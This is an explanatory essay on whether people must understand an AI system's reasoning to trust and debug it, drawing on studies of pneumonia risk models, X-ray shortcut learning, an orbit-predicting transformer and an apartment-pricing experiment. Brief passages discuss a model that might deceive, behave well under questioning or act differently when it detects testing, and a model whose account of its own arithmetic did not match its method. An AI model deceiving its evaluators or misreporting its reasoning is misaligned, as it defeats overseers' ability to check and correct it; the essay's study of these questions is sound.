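# Whether people must understand an AI system's reasoning in order to trust and debug it

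## What it means to understand, trust and debug an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now read medical scans and write software, but usually nobody, including their developers, can follow in detail how they reach their answers. Researchers call such systems opaque, or "black boxes". The field of interpretability tries to explain how they work, and people disagree about how much depends on its success. One camp holds that people can trust and repair an AI system only if they can follow its reasoning. The other points out that people rely on many devices in medicine and engineering without understanding them, and holds that trials, track records or proof-checking can likewise take the place of understanding for AI. Another concern in the dispute is that a system nobody understands may have found a way to score well that has little to do with the job its makers wanted done.

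### How a neural network gets its rules

Most of the systems in question are neural networks, which are very large arithmetic formulas built from small parts called units. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) describes a simple version in which a unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results, and passes on a signal if the total exceeds a threshold. For example, if the inputs are 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are 2 and −1, and the threshold is 1, the total is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, so the unit passes on a signal. If the second weight is changed to −2, the total drops to 0.6 and the unit sends no signal.

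The network's units are arranged in layers. For a photograph, the input layer holds the brightness of the pixels, the output layer has a unit for each possible label ("cat", "not cat"), and the hidden layers compute the steps in between. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. The activations of a whole layer form a list of numbers, or vector, which is the network's representation of the photograph at that stage. Language models also represent words as vectors, which pass through the layers to produce a score for each word that might come next.

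Training sets the weights, which begin as more or less random numbers. The developers run an example with a known answer through the network and measure how far off the output is. Backpropagation then works back through the layers and finds, for every weight, whether raising it slightly would increase or reduce the error. The training program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then moves on to further examples. After enough rounds, the network may correctly label photographs that were never in the training data. The developers designed the layout, the error measure and the adjustment procedure, but nobody chose the weights or wrote a rule like "pointed ears count towards cat".

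A person can have a complete list of a system's weights and still not know how it works. Fleisher distinguishes this problem from trade secrecy and from most people's inability to read code. Even the programmers, who know how every unit works, cannot say why the whole system is reliable, because some networks have hundreds of billions of connections and it is often unclear what any of them contributes. He doubts that a full map of the network would solve this, since the features a network tracks may be so complicated that they look arbitrary to people. A representation that is useful for the task but matches no concept people already have is called a non-human representation. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei repeats his colleague Chris Olah's description of these systems as "grown more than they are built".

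### Four things a person might understand

Suppose a bank's computer turns down a loan. The most demanding request is to see the calculation itself. If the bank uses a short table that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments, a clerk can redo the sum by hand. Researchers call such a model interpretable, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for many uses interpretable models are about as accurate as opaque ones.

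If the bank uses a language model, the model may write out reasons before giving its verdict. Anyone can read this text, called a chain of thought, but it may not describe how the model reached the verdict. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a model that added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one approximating the sum and the other finding its last digit. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described the standard method of carrying the one.

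An after-the-fact explanation comes from a separate method applied to an opaque model. A popular one, LIME, fits a simple equation to the model's behaviour around a single case and uses it to identify which facts about the applicant counted most. The equation only approximates the model's calculation and sometimes gives a different answer, so a regulator who asks for the calculation and receives a LIME equation gets only an approximation. Critics call such explanations rationalizations. Fleisher replies that idealized scientific models also misdescribe their objects and still give real understanding of them. That seems right, but it leaves open how well a particular explanation matches what produced the output, a property researchers call faithfulness. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) makes faithfulness to the system's internal decision logic a baseline requirement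 for any interpretation method.

Last, a person may understand only the output. Anyone who knows the rules of sudoku can check a finished grid without knowing how the solver filled it in. A loan decision is harder to check, because the bank learns only years later whether a borrower repaid, and never learns whether the people it refused would have.

### Warranted trust, and three steps of debugging

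It is easy to make people feel confident in a system. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), a loan-approval experiment, people worked through 15 scenarios with each AI system and then rated their trust. The average rating was 2.98 with no explanation and 4.22 with interactive explanations. Novices responded most to the mere presence of an explanation, while experts' trust was better matched to the system they were using. The study is preliminary, and a higher trust rating does not show whether the system deserved it.

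In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) distinguish trust from warranted trust. They define trust as a person's belief that a system will keep a particular "contract", such as being accurate or treating groups alike, when that person stands to lose if it doesn't. Trust is warranted when the system's ability to keep the contract causes it. One can test this by secretly making the model worse at keeping the contract. If users' trust falls, it was at least partly warranted; if not, it rested on something else, such as a polished interface. On this definition, a person can trust a good system for a bad reason. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise holds that trust can be appropriate, in that it fits the system, without being warranted.

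Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways to earn warranted trust, using the example of a doctor. Patients may believe her because she cites respectable studies for her advice, or because she has a long history of correct diagnoses. To trust an AI system in the first way, users must understand its real reasoning and already have some idea of what good reasoning on the subject looks like. A readable model is therefore not enough, and a layman gains little from even a tiny decision tree on a specialist question. Trust based on a record doesn't require seeing the reasoning, but it is what they call "trust in the evaluation scheme".

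Debugging has three steps that people often confuse: detecting a fault, locating it and repairing it. Staff at a bank detect a fault when they notice that its loan model refuses too many self-employed applicants. Locating the fault means finding out whether it comes from the old loan records, the error measure or a learned pattern in the weights. Repairing it means changing the model so that self-employed applicants get sound decisions without making decisions worse for anyone else.

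### Necessary for what?

"People must understand AI systems" can mean that understanding is necessary for warranted trust, for debugging, or for knowing that the system has solved the right problem.

A household smoke alarm shows how understanding, trusting and debugging a system differ. Suppose a fire laboratory tests one model in hundreds of real fires and the alarm sounds every time. Buyers then have good grounds to rely on it without knowing anything about the circuit, but anyone who wants to repair an alarm that keeps going off at night should know what triggers it. A landlord who simply replaces faulty alarms doesn't need that knowledge. But suppose he can check an alarm only by pressing its test button, which tests just the battery and the horn. A hundred successful presses give him no evidence that the alarm detects smoke, and if he may not light anything in the building, he has to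 know the circuit to find out whether it does. A tenant who ignores that rule can hold a smouldering match under the alarm and find out in ten seconds without opening the case. She still cannot tell whether it would detect a slow fire inside a sofa unless someone who understands the sensor tells her.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed papers calling for interpretable models and found that their reasons differed. The reasons included trust, fairness, finding possible causes that scientists could test, and giving human decision-makers useful information. Another was assurance that a model would still work when conditions changed or when people gamed it, as borrowers do when they request higher credit limits to improve their debt ratio. Lipton observes that if trust is just confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy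 and interpretability is not needed for trust.

He found that people define understanding just as loosely. It can mean that a person could work through the whole model in reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that someone can prove things about the training procedure. He notes that humans meet none of these standards. A simple weighted sum with thousands of inputs fails the first. It can also fail the second, because the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

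Lipton thinks demands for interpretation all arise when the score a model was trained on doesn't match what people care about in the real world. For example, an employer wants hiring to be productive, ethical and legal, but only productivity is easy to put into a formula.

### The case for understanding, and Shen's case against

Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that developers who cannot see a model's mechanisms cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour, and so struggle to rule it out. He grants that testing from outside helps, but it is weakest where the stakes are highest. If the suspected fault is a tendency to deceive, good behaviour under questioning is poor evidence of safety, because a deceptive model could behave well too. Amodei has a commercial interest here, since he says Anthropic hopes to turn interpretability into a selling point, and he conceded in 2025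 that there was not yet solid evidence of deception in truly real-world settings, but his argument about evidence does not depend on either fact.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, takes the opposite view, and his subtitle states it without hedging: interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while interaction with the black box is both. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Heart patients check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker and gradually stop. For Shen an AI system is a tool that turns inputs into outputs, the same way each time if the random settings are held fixed, so to trust it is to forecast its behaviour. He writes the forecast as a probability:

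P(the model succeeds on the contract | behaviour certificates)

The contract specifies the tasks, the kind of data and what counts as success. A behaviour certificate consists of evidence and the conclusion it supports. The evidence might be a test result on new data or a proof that rearranging the inputs cannot change the answer. Shen sets out a ladder of model access to show who can gather what evidence.

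| Level | What the person has | What the person can find out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No knowledge that the model exists | Nothing |
| 1 | Knowledge of the model, limited chances to run it | Sample inputs and outputs |
| 2 | Freedom to run it at will, no view inside | How it performs on any task and data |
| 3 | Freedom to run it, and a view inside | What it has learned and how it decides |

Shen argues that forecasting behaviour takes evidence about behaviour, which someone at level 2 can collect on any task and any data. Level 2 is therefore sufficient, and the view inside the model that level 3 adds is not necessary. He also argues that a view inside is not enough without running the model, since programmers test code they have read, and regulators want drug trials however good the theory. This last claim is weaker in the text than in the subtitle, because Shen allows that inspection alone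 can be enough for simple models and simple contracts, and claims only that running the model is necessary on "many real problems".

Testers cannot try every possible input to an AI system, so they have to sample. Even a form with a hundred yes-or-no boxes can be filled in about 10³⁰ ways, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years. Photographs and paragraphs have far more possible variations. A system that fails once in a thousand cases has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 random trials (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so 3,000 clean passes are decent evidence of a lower failure rate. But this calculation holds only if future cases come from the same source as the test cases. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) raises this problem for any track record, however broad. Only something that persists from case to case can support trust in a new one,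 and saying what persists begins to describe how the system works.

Shen admits that trust from level 2 can take "enormous effort" in practice, and that looking inside a model can reveal a weakness with little or no data. His example is an image classifier that recognized chocolate sauce by the spoons in the picture. Someone who learns this can predict that it will fail on photographs of sauce without a spoon before collecting any. His claim is therefore best read as describing what is possible in principle for a tester with ample time and a well-written contract. Amodei's case is the hardest for this claim. If a model behaves differently when it can detect that it is being tested, the tester needs inputs that the model cannot distinguish from real use, and being able to run the model freely does not by itself provide them.

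Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, defend trust in opaque systems but concede that internal mechanisms still matter a great deal for safety and debugging. They recommend treating an AI system as people treat each other, by cross-examining it and checking it for consistency. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) finds that most kinds of trust are achievable for opaque systems, and adds that explanations are not a shortcut to trust, because users have to trust the explanations too.

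Shen concedes less about debugging. Shen argues that a bug is unwanted behaviour, so engineers can expose it by running the model and usually remove it by training further on better data, without locating it inside the network. This often works, but a retrained model may pass the new tests only because it has learned those tests, and the fault may then return in a form nobody thought to test for.

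To make sure a system solves the right problem, Shen proposes writing a better contract that states in measurable terms what the system is for, then testing the system against it. He calls this crucial and admits it is hard. Lipton argued that people ask to see inside a model precisely when they have not managed to state their goal in measurable terms. For example, a hospital may want to know which patients need care most urgently but have only records of who died under the care they got.

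## Pneumonia risk and chest X-rays: accurate models that learned the wrong thing

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several medical institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the researchers trained several kinds of model on old patient records. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers rejected them as too risky for real patients.

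The project scored its models by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The project chose logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about a patient by a weight and adds up the results, even though it reached only 0.77 on one set of records, compared with 0.86 for the neural networks.

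The reason came from a less accurate program that learned rules people could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A doctor who followed the rule would have sent asthmatic patients home without the intensive care they needed.

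Caruana and colleagues write that the neural networks had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern too. They report no test of this, but it is a safe inference because logistic regression had learned it from the same records. The team knew several ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients or deleting the asthma column, but had no good way to find out what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia may also get unusually intensive treatment, and a network could have learned to rate them as low-risk. With logistic regression, the team could read the list of weights and change the one for asthma from negative to positive.

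### Reading and editing an additive model

Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, which had 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients. They wanted a model that was as readable as logistic regression but could follow curves instead of straight lines. They used a generalized additive model with pairwise terms, or GA2M:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g converts that probability into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which risks can be added. β₀ is the score every patient starts with. Each fⱼ is a curve that turns one fact, such as age, into points, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid that adds points for a combination of two facts, such as age and cancer. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are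 no grids.

The training program first fits the single curves. It then ranks all 1,035 pairs of facts by how much of the remaining error each would explain, and in this case it kept ten. The model therefore has 56 terms, and a doctor can look at a graph of each.

On the age graph, the line is flat at about −0.27 until age 50, crosses zero at about 70, and reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. A doctor can see from this that youth lowers the risk, that the risk rises fastest in the seventies and eighties, and how much it rises. The graph also has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first comes from changes in insurance or activity at retirement, and that the second may come from doctors treating patients over 85 differently, though they allow that the second may be an accident of the data.

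To get a patient's risk, a doctor adds up the points and converts the total to a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). In the example below, the baseline and age score come from the pneumonia study, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Term | Patient's value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | same for everyone | −2.20 |
| Age | 82 | +0.20 |
| Blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble | high | +0.25 |
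| Breathing rate | near normal | −0.15 |
| Asthma | yes | −0.30 |
| All other terms together | | −0.10 |
| Total | | −2.30 |

The total of −2.30 gives a 9 per cent risk of death. If the hospital admits everyone above 10 per cent, this patient goes home. A doctor who distrusts the asthma graph can flatten it to zero, which raises the total to −2.00 and the risk to 12 per cent, so the hospital admits her. If the doctor instead redraws the graph so that asthma adds 0.30 points, the risk becomes 15 per cent. Neither edit changes the other 55 graphs. The training program centres every graph so that its scores average zero over the training patients, so a doctor can remove one without shifting the model's predictions up or down overall.

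The new model had learned the asthma pattern, as expected. It had also learned to associate chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of death, which the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that, as with asthma, the cause was earlier and more intensive care, but they wanted to investigate before editing the model. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape because staff had entered every normal rate as zero, so no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

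The chest-pain graph shows exactly how the model uses chest pain, but not whether chest pain goes with survival because of quick treatment or for some other reason. A doctor has to work that out from medical knowledge or further data. Editing the graphs has a similar limit. Caruana and colleagues note that the graphs depend on which other facts are in the model, because many facts go together. Wheezing is one of the 46 facts, and some of asthma's apparent protection may appear in the wheezing graph, where a doctor who has just corrected the asthma graph could miss it.

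A tester can find the asthma rule without a readable model, by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in every record and watching the opaque neural network's predicted risks fall. A supporter of Shen's view, that running a model is enough to establish trust in it, could point to this test, and with 46 facts the tester could quickly repeat it for each one. But changing one fact at a time would miss a dangerous rule about a combination, such as elderly diabetics with a low temperature. A neural network may combine any number of facts, and nobody can try every combination. The additive model has only 56 parts, so a doctor who has looked at all of them has seen everything the model can do.

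### X-ray networks that recognized the hospital

An X-ray has no named features, such as "asthma", for a doctor to check. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained image networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and used X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network only for testing. All the scores below are for images not used in training.

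| Source of training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC on images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources looked excellent on images from those sources, but its AUC fell by more than a tenth on images from Indiana. The networks trained on a single source also did clearly worse on images from the other source, though their smaller drops in Indiana could have been due to chance. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so all the scores there are rough estimates.

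The AUC of 0.931 is suspicious even without the Indiana result. When Zech and colleagues scored the same network on each hospital's images separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It did better on the combined images than on either hospital's alone because 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia and only 1.2 per cent of the NIH images did. The AUC is the share of pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in which the model rates the sick patient higher. In the combined data, about 73 per cent of those pairs match a sick Mount Sinai patient with a healthy NIH patient, and a model gets all of them right if it rates Mount Sinai images higher. Zech and colleagues also ranked the images by hospital alone and got an AUC of 0.861.

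Researchers call a pattern like this a shortcut, because it predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the task is about. Systems other than neural networks find shortcuts too. According to the magazine Nautilus, Adrian Thompson of Sussex University used a computer in 1996 to design, by trial and error, a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. The circuit worked almost perfectly, but it depended on faint electrical interference between neighbouring parts, some of which were not wired to the rest. When Thompson copied the layout to another batch of components, it failed.

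To test whether the X-ray networks used the hospital as a shortcut, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. The networks relied more on the hospital when it better predicted the diagnosis. With 5 per cent pneumonia at both hospitals, a network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the score on new images from those two hospitals rose to 0.899, while the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

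This experiment is the best evidence in the study, and it did not require looking inside any network. It also suggests a repair, since equalizing pneumonia rates at the two hospitals removed the gap. This supports Shen's claim that engineers can often fix a fault with better training data without finding it in the weights. However, they had to know which imbalance to correct, and there were others less obvious than the hospital.

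Examining the models and the images revealed details that the scores could not. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital from the X-ray, and it was right for 99.95 per cent of NIH images and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that contribute most to an answer, highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the tokens would not have fixed the problem, because when the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 squares, an average of about 36 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent confidence.

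Restricting a model to one hospital would not have solved the problem either. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images from Mount Sinai came from the emergency department or the wards. Zech and colleagues worked out why only when they looked through the images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with light and dark reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so the brand of scanner was a clue to the diagnosis.

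### The same mistake during the COVID-19 pandemic

Two years later many research groups announced networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) tested networks of this type and found that they relied on shortcuts too. The disease was new and images were scarce, so many groups took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their images of healthy or otherwise ill patients from another. A network trained on such data can get every answer right by recognizing which collection an image came from. Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

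The researchers made their discoveries in the same order as in the pneumonia study. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that they first saw accuracy drop on new datasets and then set out to find the shortcuts. They used saliency maps, which mark the regions that matter most to a prediction. In the preprint of the study, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, the maps often highlight the left-right markers, whose style differed between the collections, and arrows that appeared in only one of them. They also highlight the image edges and the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not normally use to assess COVID-19. These features probably reflect how each source positioned its patients.

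Such maps can mislead in both directions. Some also highlighted the lungs, which is consistent with the network having learned something real about the disease, but a map shows only where a network responds, not what it responds to. A bright patch over the lungs could reflect an infection or the contrast setting of a scanner. DeGrave and colleagues have a strong case because the drops in performance on new data agree with the maps, which alone could only have suggested features the networks might be relying on.

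The problem continued after the early pandemic datasets. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports a COVID-19 network that scored 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, collected over a partly later period. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* includes maps of correct diagnoses that show a network responding to the lower lungs, as a doctor would hope, but also to heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and notes on the image.

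### Whether a readable model costs accuracy

Many researchers have assumed that readable models are much less accurate, so a hospital must choose between accuracy and being able to see a model's errors. Nautilus describes a chart by David Gunning, a programme manager at the American defence research agency DARPA, that places deep neural networks at the least understandable end and decision trees, which tend to be less accurate, at the most understandable end. The article also reports that Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, built a neural network for an insurance company but also offered it a less accurate set of rules, which the company chose.

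Caruana and colleagues compared their additive models with random forests and boosted trees, two opaque methods that combine the outputs of many decision trees. The models predicted pneumonia deaths and, in a much larger dataset, which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Can a person read it? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
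| Additive model, single facts only | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA2M came first on pneumonia and nearly tied for first on returns to hospital. The table includes no neural networks, but according to the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the GA2M was as accurate as the best networks that the 1990s project had trained on the pneumonia data. The differences between the models in the table are small. The best pneumonia model scored 0.0144 higher than the worst, which means it ordered about 14 more pairs correctly in every thousand. The table shows that the trade-off can disappear, but it isn't evidence that this always happens, because it covers only two datasets from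 one field and methods for tabular data have improved since 2015.

One choice meant to make the model easier to read also made it perform slightly worse. The doctors in the 1990s project had divided age and other measurements into ranges that made medical sense to them, such as 40 to 54 and 55 to 63. When Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on those ranges instead of the raw numbers, its AUC dropped by about 0.01. With the raw numbers, the model learned its own curves, which people could still read.

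Rudin argued in 2019 that this is the usual situation for tabular data, where each column already stands for something meaningful, like age or blood pressure. Part of her reasoning rests on the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If L(f) is the error of a model f and L* is the lowest error anyone can reach, the set of nearly-best models is:

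R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

Here ε is a loss of accuracy too small to matter. When R(ε) contains a great many models of different kinds, at least one of them is probably simple, so a hospital should look for a simple model before settling for an opaque one. This argument doesn't prove that a simple model exists for a particular dataset, and finding one may take much more work than training a standard opaque model. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that only an opaque model will work.

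For the same reason, a good test score is weaker evidence than it looks. If many models score about equally well, some may treat asthma as protective and others may not, and a hospital can't tell from the score which kind it has bought. Chance events during training can also lead to different X-ray networks, so DeGrave and colleagues built and examined hundreds of them instead of one.

Rudin's argument is much weaker for images. Zech and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total. An additive model could have a graph for the brightness of each pixel, but the same pixel may fall on a rib in one patient and on the lung in the next, so the graph would mean nothing to a doctor and predict very little. The network has to build its own features from the pixels, and the one in this study had nearly seven million adjustable numbers for doing so. Rudin told Nautilus that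 interpretations of vision systems are "completely within the eye of the beholder", and she doubted explanations made after the fact because a complex model allows many of them.

Readable models suit some text tasks but not others. To learn which Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, Zech and colleagues classified the radiologists' written reports using logistic regression on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. A person can read such a model because it is a list of phrases with weights, and it suits a narrow job with standard vocabulary. Answering questions or writing software depends on how words relate across whole pages, and nobody has a readable model that handles this nearly as well as the large opaque ones.

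Even a table becomes harder to read as it gains columns. The model that predicted returns to hospital had over 4,000 terms, too many for any doctor to go through, so Caruana and colleagues showed the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. One patient had been admitted 19 times in the past year, and another was receiving a series of cancer drugs. A doctor can check a prediction explained this way, but a dangerous term that affects few patients could still go unnoticed among the 4,000, much as it could in a neural network.

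### A network that predicted orbits without Newton's law

In the hospital studies, nobody knew the complete right answer, so it was hard to say exactly what the models had missed. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied planetary orbits, whose laws physicists have known for over three centuries. They simulated ten million solar systems, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

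Gravity determines how the planets in the simulation move. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as F = G·m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had learned this law should need only a few examples to start predicting forces. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the finished network a little further on the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system, but it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly.

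They repeated the exercise with the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's answers. Five different samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of which was Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. They also gave a simple method the true masses, positions and speeds in place of the network's representation. The formula search then found Newton's law every time, so the examples were sufficient for the task.

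Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on piecemeal rules of thumb. They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks that nearly always named legal moves often got the board wrong when the researchers trained them to reconstruct it. However, the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. The networks had kept only as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move.

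The researchers tested how the network behaved on a new task, so they didn't need to find the force in its weights. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the network to find out why it had failed. Vafa's network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, and at the start of training it had no information that label 3,000 is next to label 3,001. Liu and colleagues searched its internal vectors for a direction that matched the true coordinate and found only a rough match, with an R² of 0.86. A network that represents positions this roughly can't calculate distances accurately, and it needs those distances to calculate gravity.

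They then trained new networks on ordinary numbers instead of labels, in a simpler simulation with one planet. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 past positions, the researchers could read the sizes and shapes of the orbits from the networks' internal vectors almost perfectly. This was the method of Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. A network with only two past positions can't fit an ellipse, and its vectors held the gravitational force instead (R² = 0.999).

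Liu and colleagues' result shows that whether a network has learned the wrong thing depends on what it will be used for. The networks that used ellipses made better long-range predictions than the ones that used forces, because a long record evens out small errors. Ellipses are therefore the right thing to learn for predicting where Mars will be next year, but not for a different problem, such as calculating the force on a planet or the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine. The result also shows how inspection can help with debugging. Vafa and colleagues had detected the fault without looking inside the network, and Liu and colleagues traced part of it to the labels and changed the design so that the network learned the force.

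### Would better test data have exposed these failures?

A defender of testing can argue that all of these models passed bad tests, and that good tests would have caught their flaws without anyone examining how the models worked. This is largely right for the X-ray networks. Testing them on images from a new hospital or collection revealed the drop in accuracy, and researchers used heatmaps afterwards. Zech and colleagues recommend testing on images from many different hospitals.

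They also describe a shortcut that such tests would miss. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. A network that has learned to spot tubes would do well wherever doctors use them, but it could miss the patient who most needs the diagnosis, who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet.

The asthma pattern is of this type. Another hospital that sends asthmatic patients straight to intensive care would have similar records, and the faulty model would pass a test on them. It might even do slightly better than a corrected model, since asthma is associated with survival in those records. To expose the error, the test would need to include asthmatic patients who did not get the special care. Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' treatment to collect such data is usually unethical.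 A clinical trial of the model would have produced the missing data, but some of the asthmatic patients might have died. In a 2017 talk, Caruana said that even a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, would not be safe to use until an expert had understood and edited it.

That claim is stronger than the pneumonia case supports, because a tester who changed the asthma entry in the records would also have found the fault. But the tester would have seen only that the predicted risk went down. To recognize this as an error, someone still had to know that asthma is dangerous, which no test score showed.

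More test data of the same kind would not have exposed the network's failure on orbits, since its predictions were already almost perfect. Vafa and colleagues exposed it with a different task, and they could check the answers only because they already knew Newton's law. They list this as a limitation of their method, which can compare a network only with an explanation specified beforehand. Researchers who train a network on proteins or the weather, hoping to find an unknown law, will have no such formula to check it against.

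## Apartment prices: whether people catch a model's mistakes when shown its workings

The doctors on the pneumonia project caught the asthma rule because they could read it and knew enough medicine to see that it was wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people in general catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a model.

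### The same predictions with the workings shown or hidden

In the first experiment, 1,250 participants all saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway. The model was a linear regression, a weighted sum of the facts it used. Two groups had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and two groups had a model that used all eight. In each pair, one group could see the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while the other saw only the prediction. A fifth group had no model. The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded prediction for every apartment but one, so differences between the groups had to come from what was on the screen.

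Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. Their answers on the first ten, which were ordinary, show how well people could predict the model and how closely they followed it. The last two had odd layouts, and the model badly overpriced them, so anyone who noticed the mistake should have given an estimate lower than the model's.

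The averages below, from the version of the study published in 2021, cover the ten ordinary apartments.

| Group | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and the model's | Error in estimating the real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workings shown, two facts | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Workings shown, eight facts | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Workings hidden, two facts | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
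| Workings hidden, eight facts | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were by far the best at predicting its estimates. They didn't follow those estimates more closely, even though copying them would have made their own more accurate on ordinary apartments. Their stated confidence in the model was a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than that of people given the eight-fact model with its workings hidden. Every group with a model estimated prices a good deal more accurately than the group without one, but showing the workings didn't improve accuracy further.

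The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the second and third bathrooms alone added $700,000 to the model's price. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it has no real price, but they were confident that the model's figure was far too high. The four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million, and people who could see the model's workings stayed closer to its figure than people who could not. A gap that large would appear by chance about three times in a thousand if seeing the workings made no difference.

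The other odd apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The groups' estimates differed from the model's by similar amounts, but people who had seen the workings made larger errors in estimating the real price. People with no model did better on this apartment than people with one. A second experiment showed 750 new participants prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused the first participants. The main results were nearly the same.

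### Why the workings got in the way

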